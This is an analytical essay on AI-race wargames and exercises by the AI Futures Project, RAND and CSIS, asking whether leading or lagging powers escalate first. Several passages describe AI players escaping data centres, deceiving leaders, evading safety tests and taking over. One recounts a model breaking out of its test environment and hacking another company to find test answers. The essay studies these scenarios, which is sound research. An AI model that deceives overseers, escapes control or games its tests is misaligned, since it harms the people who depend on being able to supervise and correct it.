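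The scenario also shows why the side that is behind grows desperate. By August 2027, AIs have made research on better algorithms 25 times as fast at OpenBrain and 10 times as fast at DeepCent, which is two months behind. Each month, OpenBrain makes 25 months of progress at the old human pace and DeepCent makes 10, so the gap widens by 15. American companies hold 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips come from, while China approaches American diplomats about arms control without success.

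The events in *AI 2027* are a forecast, and the AI Futures Project says its goal is predictive accuracy. The project wrote the story one period at a time, scrapped it, and wrote it again, drawing on trends in computing, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 exercises. It does not say in how many games, if any, a Chinese player decided to steal a model. Games that open after the theft assume it, so they can't show whether a player would choose it. *AI 2027* is therefore not evidence that "in wargames, China steals the weights."

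### What usually happens in the games

After running the exercise a little over 30 times, the project reported that cyberattacks always occurred, Taiwan was sometimes invaded, and a few games escalated to a third world war. It did not say who launched the cyberattacks or started the wars. China presumably carried out the invasions, most likely while behind in the AI race, though a Chinese player with a stolen model may well have believed by then that China was no longer behind. A cyberattack could be theft or sabotage, and a company or an AI could have launched it.

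In 2026, Kokotajlo described how the games usually go. The United States and China race, the American companies race each other, and the president and the companies fight over who controls the technology. Other countries realize late that they are about to lose their power. By the end there is usually superintelligence. He says the games tend to resemble *AI 2027* because the group ran some of them as research for it. Most games now start from that scenario, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the forecast is right.

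Some of the worst endings involve no attack by one country on another. According to the programme notes for The Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), many of the games end with one person taking over the world. Kokotajlo remembers one in which the AIs were aligned and the American president used them to become a dictator, then split the world with Xi Jinping. That game might score zero on the escalation ladder, though Europeans and many Americans in the story tried to stop the takeover.

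In a good number of games, the two presidents let the race run until something terrifying happens, often an AI escaping from its data centre, and then agree to shut the data centres down. Kokotajlo says it is usually too late by then.

### Sessions that players have described

A player's account could fill in what these summaries omit. Adler's post is the most vivid account, but it describes the set-up and what it was like to play the rogue AI, and does not record who made the first hostile move at any step of the escalation ladder.

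The most useful comparison is between two variants of the exercise that the same person played. In one, the US president was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect in reality. The American side led an international pause, and the humans won easily. This variant resembles Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a verified slowdown agreed between America and China, which the group recommends but does not predict.

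In the other variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was cautious and competent, and regarded both human extinction and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. Everyone else behaved as the organisers expect them to. This time the AIs won easily.

The difference was bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States will probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, and China will lose, so China will accept almost any pause that gives it a share of the future. In the game with the cautious United States, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners like Brazil were afraid to oppose the Americans and wouldn't back it. When China proposes the pause, a United States that isn't worried about a takeover has little reason to agree, because China has nothing it needs.

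Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder and earlier for a deal. But play began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to build a coalition or catch up in computing power.

This pair of games suggests that caution achieves more when the leading country is cautious than when the lagging one is. But each game was played only once, and they differed in more than which country was cautious. The AI's goals were drawn anew for each game, and in "Optimal China" the AI's goal was power, within some ethical limits. Friendlier goals might have saved the humans in that game too.

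The group has run about 10 Plan A games, which went much better on average than the standard ones, according to 80,000 Hours. These games begin with Washington and Beijing having informally agreed to a deal, so they test whether a slowdown works once both sides want it. Some still failed. In about two games, the governments limited computing power but couldn't see what the companies used it for. After a couple of years they had learned little about making AI safe, and the agreement collapsed without any attack when a new American administration lifted the restrictions. The AIs then took over.

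During "Optimal China", someone reached the top of the escalation ladder by destroying data centres with non-nuclear missiles. This wiped out much of the world's stock of AI chips and made Taiwan more important, because a month of its production was now much larger relative to the remaining stock. The player who described this did not say who fired. The session ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The player could still have written that China, or America, launched the missiles without identifying the person who played that country.

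People outside the project have adapted the exercise. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to find out whether their campaigns would survive a race to AGI. They played four rounds in three hours, in a scenario that began in January 2029. In the game, China was exporting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, and the advocates' mass campaigns against it in Africa had almost no effect on what people bought.

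Rivalry between the great powers soon dominated the game. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, while China sped up its own chip production and made a deal with the European Union for components. An agreement to pause AI collapsed, China started stockpiling food for a war, and by the last turn the alliances and signs of mobilisation pointed to a world war. The players do not say in their write-up who broke the pause.

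The game came close to a world war without a recorded hostile act by either government, because export controls and food reserves do not count as steps on the escalation ladder. A frustrated donor to the animal movement made the only attempt at violence, trying to assassinate the American president.

| Session | Hostile acts between the powers that players described | Who acted first |
|---|---|---|
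| Adler's session as the rogue AI | None | Not stated |
| Cautious United States | None | Not stated |
| "Optimal China" | Missile strikes on data centres | Not stated |
| Warsaw | None that count on the ladder, but preparations for war | Not stated |

The Warsaw organisers had previously run the original exercise and an animal-welfare version once each, and they report that all three games ended in escalation between America and China. This could mean that the pull towards conflict is strong enough to appear even among people who came to discuss animal welfare. But the games' shared design could also explain the result, since all three start with a race between two governments in which AI is about to become very powerful.

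Four accounts would be a small sample even if they were complete. If leaders struck first in half of all games, four games chosen at random would include no such strike about one time in 16. These four were not chosen at random. People tend to write about sessions that surprised them and to focus on what interested them, which for most of these players was whether humanity survived. An account may not mention who moved first even if someone did. The accounts are better evidence of what players found possible, such as an American-led pause or a cautious China with nothing to offer a leader that refused to slow down.

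### When the AI is one of the players

In Intelligence Rising, the teams own the AI, and a dice roll at the end decides whether it was safe. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a player pursues the AI's goals, so the AI can also be the first to escalate.

In "Optimal China" the AIs took advantage of any conflict between the humans, and they did not need to be vastly cleverer than people to do so. Once AI passed a certain level of ability, every important person needed an AI adviser to keep up with the others, so the AI was advising every side. The companies' safety tests missed the problem because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided.

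Suppose the president's AI adviser exaggerates the evidence that China is about to overtake the United States, and the president orders an attack on the power supply of a Chinese data centre. On the ladder, this counts as sabotage by the United States. Someone who scored the game correctly by the usual method would leave out the AI, which caused the attack by convincing the president that the United States was losing its lead. An AI adviser that both governments trust could influence which of them believes it is behind.

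An AI can also commit hostile acts itself. 80,000 Hours recounts a real incident at OpenAI in which a model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the test answers. If the victim had been a Chinese lab, Beijing might reasonably have concluded that the Americans had stolen from the lab, even though nobody in the American government would have ordered the theft or known about it.

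A misaligned AI may have reason to avoid war, because it runs in data centres that missiles can destroy. In *AI 2027*, the misaligned system, Agent-4, benefits from the rivalry without starting a fight. When researchers find signs that it is working against them and ask to suspend it, others in the company reply that DeepCent is only two months behind. A tense race that stops short of bombing may suit such an AI best. If so, games in which the AI was doing well would show little movement up the escalation ladder.

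Sometimes the AI players asked for restraint. In one game, Kokotajlo says, the AIs at several companies told anyone who would listen that they probably could not make the next generation safe, and recommended a pause. The chief executives told them to go faster, or a competitor would win.

How much the AI achieves depends heavily on the person playing it and on the facilitator. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence, which would make the games too easy for the humans. But the games may also overstate how well an AI could gain power through persuasion, since that works only if the facilitator rules that people believe the AI. The player who described "Optimal China" was not sure that real AIs would be so persuasive.

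A rogue AI can also push the two governments to cooperate. Kokotajlo has seen one such situation about four times. The AI is moving between small groups of laptops to avoid the police, and its escape has frightened the governments into shutting down most of the world's data centres and working out a safer way to continue. Meanwhile the United States, China or both are breaking the spirit of the agreement by running a secret project on a small number of smuggled chips. Kokotajlo does not say whether the side that had been ahead or the side that had been behind was more likely to cheat, and the games ran out of time before anyone could find out who would win.

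## Simulated cabinets and exercises with officials

In the AI Futures Project's game, a player who orders a cyberattack learns by the next turn what it achieved and how the victim reacted. RAND's exercises on AI crises end once the players have advised an American president, and nobody plays the country their advice would affect. The advantage of RAND's exercises is that some players have held the kind of job they play.

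### The "Day After" format

RAND calls the exercise series Day After AGI. It had earlier used the same method to study nuclear proliferation and then information warfare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry used the method to work through an invented crisis that combined information warfare with a regional military confrontation.

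An exercise takes two hours, needs no preparation and involves 10 to 16 people. In the version that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe, they sit as the Principals Committee, with the facilitator as the National Security Advisor who convenes the meeting. Players represent the interests of the office they have been given, but they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The meeting goes like this:

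1. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis, using invented intelligence reports and news, and answers questions.
2. The players discuss what the government should try to achieve, consider courses of action that their staffs have prepared, and recommend something to the president.
3. The story moves forward, usually for the worse. The expert briefs the committee again, and it makes new recommendations.
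4. The players look back at their first advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent it.

The crisis is set 12 to 18 months after the day of play, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are now. This leaves more room for doubt than the AI Futures Project's exercise does. But the staff's prepared options may steer the exercise. A player who supports sabotage may have thought of it independently or picked it from a list.

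Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that his team had run 52 exercises over the past year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 or 14 players per exercise. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* web page.

A notetaker records each discussion. RAND analysts who watched the exercises then compare notes from several runs of the same scenario to identify the issues on which the players' advice depended, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans they wished somebody had written. Girven says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. The method suits that goal, but it isn't designed to measure how often committees choose to attack. If 11 of 12 players in one room want to sabotage a Chinese project and 7 of 12 do in another, both rooms could produce the same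 entry in a list of key issues.

The players also vary a good deal. Smith and colleagues give the make-up of their four groups:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

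Only 17 of the 50 players had government experience of this kind, and 11 of those played in the fourth and last run. The former officials included deputy secretaries, and the serving ones included political appointees, civil servants and military officers. The players in the third run were almost all analysts, mostly junior. Comparing the third and fourth runs could give a first hint of whether officials choose differently from analysts, but Smith and colleagues mostly report the four runs together.

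### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

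Spending money on research is ordinary competition, so the scenario starts without a hostile act by China. Any escalation has to come from the American committee. By the second turn the committee probably believes it is in the lead, at least if it trusts the company. Two of the main things players had to decide were whether to trust the company and whether China's 12-month timetable was credible.

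Much of the players' advice was about speeding up American AI development through measures that are not on the escalation ladder. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified government data.

Players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one argued for a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Predd and colleagues also found that players' views on this question affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable.

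Patell and Guest's model of preventive attacks shows how one belief can have such a large effect. Suppose two players agree that, if a decisive advantage is possible, China has a 50% chance of being on course for one and a 50% chance of using it aggressively. The first player thinks there is a 90% chance that such an advantage is possible, and the second thinks there is a 30% chance. The first therefore puts the overall danger at 22.5% and the second at 7.5%. If war is worthwhile only above 20%, as in the earlier invented example, the first player favours an attack and the second doesn't, although they agree about everything else, including China's intentions.

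Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI threatening humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China that Predd and colleagues call an entente.

The two disagreements are distinct, because a person who believes in a first-mover advantage can want a deal with China for exactly that reason, before either side gets the advantage. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who want the winner to guarantee the loser's autonomy, hold roughly this view. In Two Moonshots, players' belief in a lasting advantage seems to have determined how drastic and urgent a response they would accept, while their ranking of the dangers seems to have determined whether they wanted to work against China or with it.

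"Countering" China's progress could mean tighter export controls, which don't count as escalation here, or a cyberattack on a data centre, which does. So Two Moonshots shows that some people advising a leader were willing to risk a less stable relationship with the laggard, but it doesn't show leaders attacking.

In their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's project partly because the rival might lose control of it. In these six runs, the players who took safety risks most seriously leaned towards an agreement instead. But they were advising a country that was probably ahead and had something to offer. In the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" game, a cautious China that was behind found that America had little reason to agree to a pause. A country in that position may find sabotage more attractive.

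### Cyber Surprise, and what being behind changes

Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series, reverses the positions. China fields an AI system that is better at cyber operations than anything the United States has, and the committee has to advise the president. According to a machine-written summary of RAND's March 2026 report on the scenario, players leaned towards acquiring the Chinese system or disrupting it, which would normally mean theft or sabotage, the two lowest steps on the ladder. The summary is weaker evidence than RAND's own wording, and it is unclear from "leaned" how many players disagreed.

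The two scenarios suggest that a simulated American government argues about whether to confront China or make a deal with it when the US is roughly level or ahead, but mostly agrees on hostile action when the US is behind. This fits Mueller's argument that states take bigger risks when the alternative looks worse, and it fits the "bad losers" in Intelligence Rising. It would also be more informative than most of the evidence so far, because the side that turned aggressive was American and largely played by Americans, rather than a China imagined by Westerners.

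However, the scenarios differ in much more than who is ahead. In Two Moonshots, China has a plan and a budget for a programme that has only just begun. In Cyber Surprise, it has a working system that spies can copy and hackers can attack. Players may have recommended theft only in Cyber Surprise because there was far more to steal.

The kind of technology also differs. China could use a superior cyber AI against American networks as soon as it had one, so an American player who wants to disrupt the system may be trying to disarm a weapon rather than win a race. A government ahead in general AI might do the same if a rival fielded a dangerous new cyber tool, in which case the leader would be the one to escalate.

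Cyber Surprise also gives players less to disagree about. In Two Moonshots they argued over what AGI was, whether the claims were true and whether being first would matter. If China already has a better cyber system, the committee can see part of the advantage. That alone could make the advice more uniform, whether or not players felt desperate. The second turn of Two Moonshots also shifts the discussion from China to an American company, leaving less time to discuss hostile options.

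A fair test would tell half the groups that China's system is better than America's and the other half that it is worse, and change nothing else. Suppose five of the six groups told that America was behind recommended sabotage, and two of the six told that it was ahead did. If being behind had no effect and the same seven of the 12 groups were going to choose sabotage anyway, a split at least this lopsided in the expected direction would still occur by chance about one time in eight. RAND's exercises are short enough to repeat dozens of times, which would give a more reliable answer than six runs on each side.

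Running the exercise more times would not make up for the missing Chinese team. A committee that recommends disrupting a Chinese system doesn't have to face China's retaliation, discover that China had already copied the system to another site, or find out whether China would have accepted an offer. The format therefore makes sabotage look less risky than it might be. It also makes an entente look easier to reach than it might be, because nobody is there to reject the terms.

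### When nobody knows who attacked

The Robot Insurgency scenario shows how a government could escalate for reasons unrelated to who is ahead in the race. At first, the players on the committee know that an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that there are similar attacks in other countries, but they don't know who is responsible. They eventually learn that rogue AI agents have attacked the world's networks.

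Smith and colleagues found that players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would prevent China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The players recognized that they couldn't mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

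If a committee wrongly blamed China in the first turn and persuaded the president to blockade Chinese ports, the United States would have escalated first on the ladder, against a government that had done nothing to it. The American players would sincerely call the blockade retaliation. A week later they would learn that they had blockaded the country whose help they needed most. Smith and colleagues don't say how many players blamed China at first, so we can't tell how close any group came to this mistake.

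Players said they would favour more aggressive and preventive responses if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps could give a government time to find out who attacked it before it threatens anyone.

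Once the committee learned that the attackers were AI agents, players in all four runs said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis. Kokotajlo says that in the AI Futures Project's games, too, an escaped AI sometimes frightens Washington and Beijing into working together. But the Robot Insurgency players also wanted to fight back, proposing measures from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. The agents had spread around the world and might well have been using data centres in China. Using an American pulse weapon there would be an armed attack, even if the Chinese government was not the target.

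### Pandemics, lost jobs and criminal hackers

Some of RAND's other scenarios focus less on rivalry between states. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption caused by AI. Neither scenario centres on a race to AGI, so they are unlikely to show a leader or laggard striking first.

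RAND Europe also ran one exercise each with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each had 15 to 20 participants, who played members of their country's cabinet. In the scenario, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), criminals are carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, an AI model whose developer the government has publicly supported and funded. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights are public, so putting pressure on one company can't stop people from using it.

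This scenario has no rival state, but the officials' difficulties would also arise in a race. They spent time debating whether they were in a crisis at all and asked for thresholds agreed in advance. They couldn't reliably test the model themselves and had to depend on what its developer chose to tell them. They also discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. A government that can't assess its own country's leading model will find it even harder to judge how far ahead a Chinese one is, and that judgement is supposed to drive a preventive attack.

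### The exercise in the Situation Room

In 2022 the American government ran its own planning exercise on an AI race. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, brought together several agencies for it, working out of the White House Situation Room. The exercise considered how an AI arms race between the United States and China might turn out, from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, and how the federal government would respond, according to *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, a January 2026 interview by Tina Nguyen in The Verge.

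The details and results are classified, so the public doesn't know who took part, whether anyone played China or whether any scenario had the United States attacking first. The exercise may not have had opposing moves. If officials worked through written scenarios, whoever wrote them decided who escalated.

Nguyen asked Sullivan whether the exercise had included a scenario in which private companies' interests won out over the government's. Sullivan said his team had assumed the United States would keep its export controls on advanced chips, and called this perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part". The assumption had some basis, since the first Trump administration's policy had been consistent with the Biden controls. But the second Trump administration allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to China in return for a 25% share of the revenue.

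American chip policy affects which side has a motive to attack. Sullivan regards chips as the main constraint on China's AI companies. If the export controls hold, China may fall further behind, and its leaders may come to see waiting as hopeless. If the United States sells the chips, China has a better chance of catching up and less reason to risk a war, but the American government may start to worry about losing its lead. An exercise that gets the policy wrong could therefore also misjudge which side is more tempted to strike.

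People who run these games worry a lot about whether Americans can play China accurately, but Sullivan and his fellow players did not foresee what the next American administration would do. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had noticed that a change of president often upset agreements between the teams, so there had been warning of this kind of surprise from at least one game.

### Members of Congress against an AI Beijing

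On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise for members and staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on competition with China. The lawmakers played the American side. An AI agent called Red Kraken, which CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, by Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding, describes the exercise.

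The game opens in the summer of 2027. China is holding its largest military exercise yet around Taiwan and effectively quarantining the island. American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to send its forces. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that players didn't know whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a de facto blockade or preparing an invasion.

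Each side had a limited number of tokens to distribute over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, airports and freight rail, and five involved AI or information, such as stolen credentials, false information and the software that plans deliveries. A side won at a target if it had at least three more tokens there than the other side. The game lasted three moves:

| Move | What the American team did | What Red Kraken did |
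|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread its defences over traditional targets and AI systems | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed | Attacked the ports again, as well as logistics software and IT services |
| 3 | Kept defending a wide range of targets | Attacked undefended AI logistics software, including the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo |

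Red Kraken seems to have had a large advantage under these rules. Suppose each side has 20 tokens (an invented number) and the Americans put two on each target. If Red Kraken knows this, it can put five tokens on each of four targets and win all four. If the Americans instead put four tokens on each of five targets and leave the rest empty, Red Kraken can win all five empty targets with only 15 tokens. An attacker who can respond to the defender's choices will find a weak point either way. The agent's repeated moves towards undefended systems therefore follow partly from arithmetic and may not reveal anything about how Chinese hackers think.

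Jensen and Harding say the exercise showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. They point out that its attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government that has spent years gaining access to American infrastructure. But an agent trained on past Chinese operations ought to produce similar attacks, so the resemblance is weak evidence of whether China's leaders would risk attacking American ports. The agent never had to make that decision in the game.

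The scenario made China escalate first by having it quarantine Taiwan, the fourth step of the ladder, before anyone made a move. The cyberattacks that followed don't meet the ladder's definition of sabotage because they were meant to slow the American military, not to damage American AI research. The American team could use its tokens to defend but had no Chinese targets to spend them on. According to Defense One, the lawmakers also had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse, but Jensen and Harding don't say what they decided.

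At least one player saw the United States as the leader in AI. Michael McCaul, a Republican from Texas, told participants that China was "three to five months behind us", and that this wasn't very long. Reporters heard the remark because he made it before the organisers asked them to leave so that the lawmakers could talk freely. China claims Taiwan for reasons other than AI, so an AI race isn't needed to explain a quarantine of the island. We can therefore learn little from a Chinese move in this game about what a country behind in AI would do to stop a rival's AGI.

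### Opening moves and missing records

In four of these exercises the public can see what China had done by the start of play, or what players suspected it of doing:

| Exercise | China's position at the start | Hostile step written into the scenario | Who played China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Launching a $200 billion AGI programme | None | Nobody |
| Cyber Surprise | Fielding a superior cyber AI | None | Nobody |
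| Robot Insurgency | A suspect in a cyberattack that rogue AI agents carried out | None by China | Nobody |
| CSIS exercise | Quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks | Blockade or similar coercion | An AI agent |
| Sullivan's exercise | Classified | Classified | Classified |

The design of each exercise determines who appears to be at fault for escalation. Only Americans could choose in the first three rows, so any escalation there might look like their fault. The CSIS row might give the opposite impression.

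RAND's reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the economic games cover 46 runs in total, out of hundreds in the whole series. As with the Intelligence Rising forms, an analyst could use the RAND notetakers' records to count how often committees recommended theft, sabotage or something worse when they believed America was ahead, and how often they did so when they believed it was behind. RAND could publish the counts without naming anyone.

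Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a scenario, and to compare different scenarios. They also want to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to find out quickly who is responsible for the attack. If everything else stayed the same, those runs could show whether better information makes a committee less likely to blame China. RAND could use the same approach to test the effect of being behind in an AI race.

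## Games with fixed moves and controlled comparisons

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are open discussions, so anyone counting the attacks in them would first have to decide what each committee meant. A game with fixed moves avoids this problem because players choose from a list, and the designers have already decided which moves are hostile.

Fixed moves also let researchers count how often players could have attacked and didn't. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising remember runners-up who attacked, but nobody recorded how often runners-up held back. Suppose people play a two-sided game 40 times, for five turns each time, and always agree about who is ahead. That makes 200 decisions by leaders and 200 by runners-up. If runners-up attack 30 times and leaders ten times, the attack rates are 15% for runners-up and 5% for leaders.

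The list of allowed moves can distort the result. A player who would rather phone Beijing can't unless the designers included that option, and players who see "launch a cyberattack" on the list may consider it when they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

### Breakwater

RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, looks well suited to this kind of counting. Two players act as rival AI powers, each choosing how much to invest, how much to keep secret and whether to take offensive action, without knowing when AGI will arrive. This description comes from a machine-written summary that doesn't include how many games people have played, what triggered attacks, or whether the player ahead or the player behind attacked first, so Breakwater can't yet support either answer.

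The uncertain date changes what a laggard gains by waiting. As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each turn, and the laggard expects to catch up in three turns. If it waits, the chance that it catches up before AGI arrives is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A laggard who knew the date could relax if AGI were ten turns away, but would have to act now or lose if it were two turns away.

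If players don't know when a game will end, they also can't save an attack for the last turn, when it would be safest. Armed attacks in Intelligence Rising came mainly near the end, and some players may have noticed that nobody would have time to retaliate.

Secrecy makes it harder to count attacks by leaders and laggards separately. If both players hide their progress, both may believe they are ahead, and whichever one attacked would then be acting as a leader. To compare leaders with laggards in such a game, the organisers would need to ask players every turn who they think is winning.

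### An experiment with 29 professionals

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is a pair of tabletop exercises from early 2023, described in *Algorithmic Stability* by CSIS, the think tank that later ran the exercise with members of Congress. The 29 players all had at least ten years of experience in national security. The exercises were about military AI in a crisis between nuclear powers, not a race to AGI.

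The players advised Green State, which has a defence treaty with a small country called Orange State. Green's nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, has a maritime dispute with Orange. The designers invented the countries so that players' opinions of China or the United States would influence them less.

The organisers assigned players at random to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups read the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group learned how extensively Purple used AI in its military and intelligence services, and that the two countries were evenly matched. The other group knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple was using it.

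1. **Crisis.** Each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, each graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory it was.
2. **Limited attack.** Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, and half got through. They killed four of Green's military advisers and perhaps 20 Orange personnel. Players recommended a military response and chose which part of Purple's "battle network" to hit, meaning its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.
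3. **Wide attack.** Purple struck major bases in both countries along with Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players chose a military response again.

The players didn't know that Purple's moves followed a script. Wargamers call such a design 1.5-sided. It ensures that every player faces the same provocations, which makes the two groups comparable.

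| What CSIS compared | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of responses in round 1 | Several instruments of power | Several instruments of power | No |
| Severity of responses in round 1 | More of the mildest options | More mid-level options | No |
| Preferred targets | Decision-making and data processing | Weapons | No |
| Expected risk of nuclear escalation, round 2 | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
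| Expected risk of nuclear escalation, round 3 | Higher than in round 2 | Higher than in round 2 | No |
| Military response in round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still non-nuclear | Yes |

What players knew about the rival's AI made no clear difference until the fighting became serious. At that point, players who didn't know what Purple's AI could do hit back harder. They called this "escalating to de-escalate" and hoped a strong conventional blow would make up for what they didn't know. Players who did know held back, partly to leave Purple a way out.

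In round 1, the group with less information chose a mid-level response 23 times (60% of its choices), compared with 14 times (36%) for the other group. CSIS suggests that these players were probing Purple to learn what it could do. The same players also used more diplomacy, hoping that contact with Purple would clear up their uncertainty about its AI.

The one significant result may be due to chance. Even if knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" difference about a quarter of the time. The null results are weak evidence of no effect, because a study with about 15 people in each group would usually miss even a rise from 40% to 70% in the share choosing a harsh response. The players also talked in their rooms, so one persuasive player could have influenced several others' choices. Some choices from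 round 1 may be missing, since the percentages imply about 77 choices, but 29 players with three choices each should have made 87.

This is still a better design than most. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, criticises the small runs and uncontrolled variables that are typical of wargaming.

CSIS's design does not fully support its conclusion that the results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, and testing whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous would require some players to face a rival without it. CSIS recognises this gap and suggests adding groups whose rival has no AI or has more AI than they do.

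Players whose rival has more AI would matter most for the question of who escalates first, because they would be the laggards. In the 2023 exercises, nobody was told whether Green was ahead or behind, and the script made Purple the aggressor from round 2 onwards. Players could have struck first only in round 1, when they disagreed about whether Purple was being hostile and nobody relied on military options alone.

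The players' discussion of targets is relevant to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's forecast that rivals will sabotage each other's AI projects. The group that knew about Purple's AI was wary of attacking large data hubs because they often share sites with energy and telecommunications infrastructure, so an attack could kill civilians and pull Purple into a wider war. The group preferred to confuse the software that advises Purple's leaders.

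The other group considered cyberattacks but wanted a physical strike, which would be quick and would show the world that Green was serious in a way covert sabotage would not. In Intelligence Rising, players tended to prefer hacking because it seemed to break fewer rules than using troops. The CSIS players had less reason to worry about the rules, since Purple had already fired missiles at them.

### A model of two countries deciding whether to hurry

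Game theory controls more than an experiment does. It fixes the moves and also replaces the players with a rule that each side does whatever gives it the best expected result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies this approach to two national governments. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risks.

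Exactly one country gets AGI first. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*, which is smaller but still positive. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added danger of a catastrophe such as losing control of the AI.

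Accelerating while the other country doesn't raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain of 0.5 − *x*. Each extra bit of probability is worth *A* − *B*. So it pays to break away from a careful rival if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Take *A* = 110, *B* = 10 and *x* = 0.2. The left side is 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the expected results are:

| | China keeps the baseline pace | China accelerates |
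|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the baseline pace** | 60 each | US 30 − *c*, China 90 − *c* |
| **United States accelerates** | US 90 − *c*, China 30 − *c* | 60 − *c* each |

If *c* is 20, the United States gets 70 by accelerating against a careful China and 60 by staying careful. Against an accelerating China, it gets 40 by accelerating and 10 by staying careful. Accelerating is better either way, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore accelerate and get 40 each, although each would get 60 if both stayed careful.

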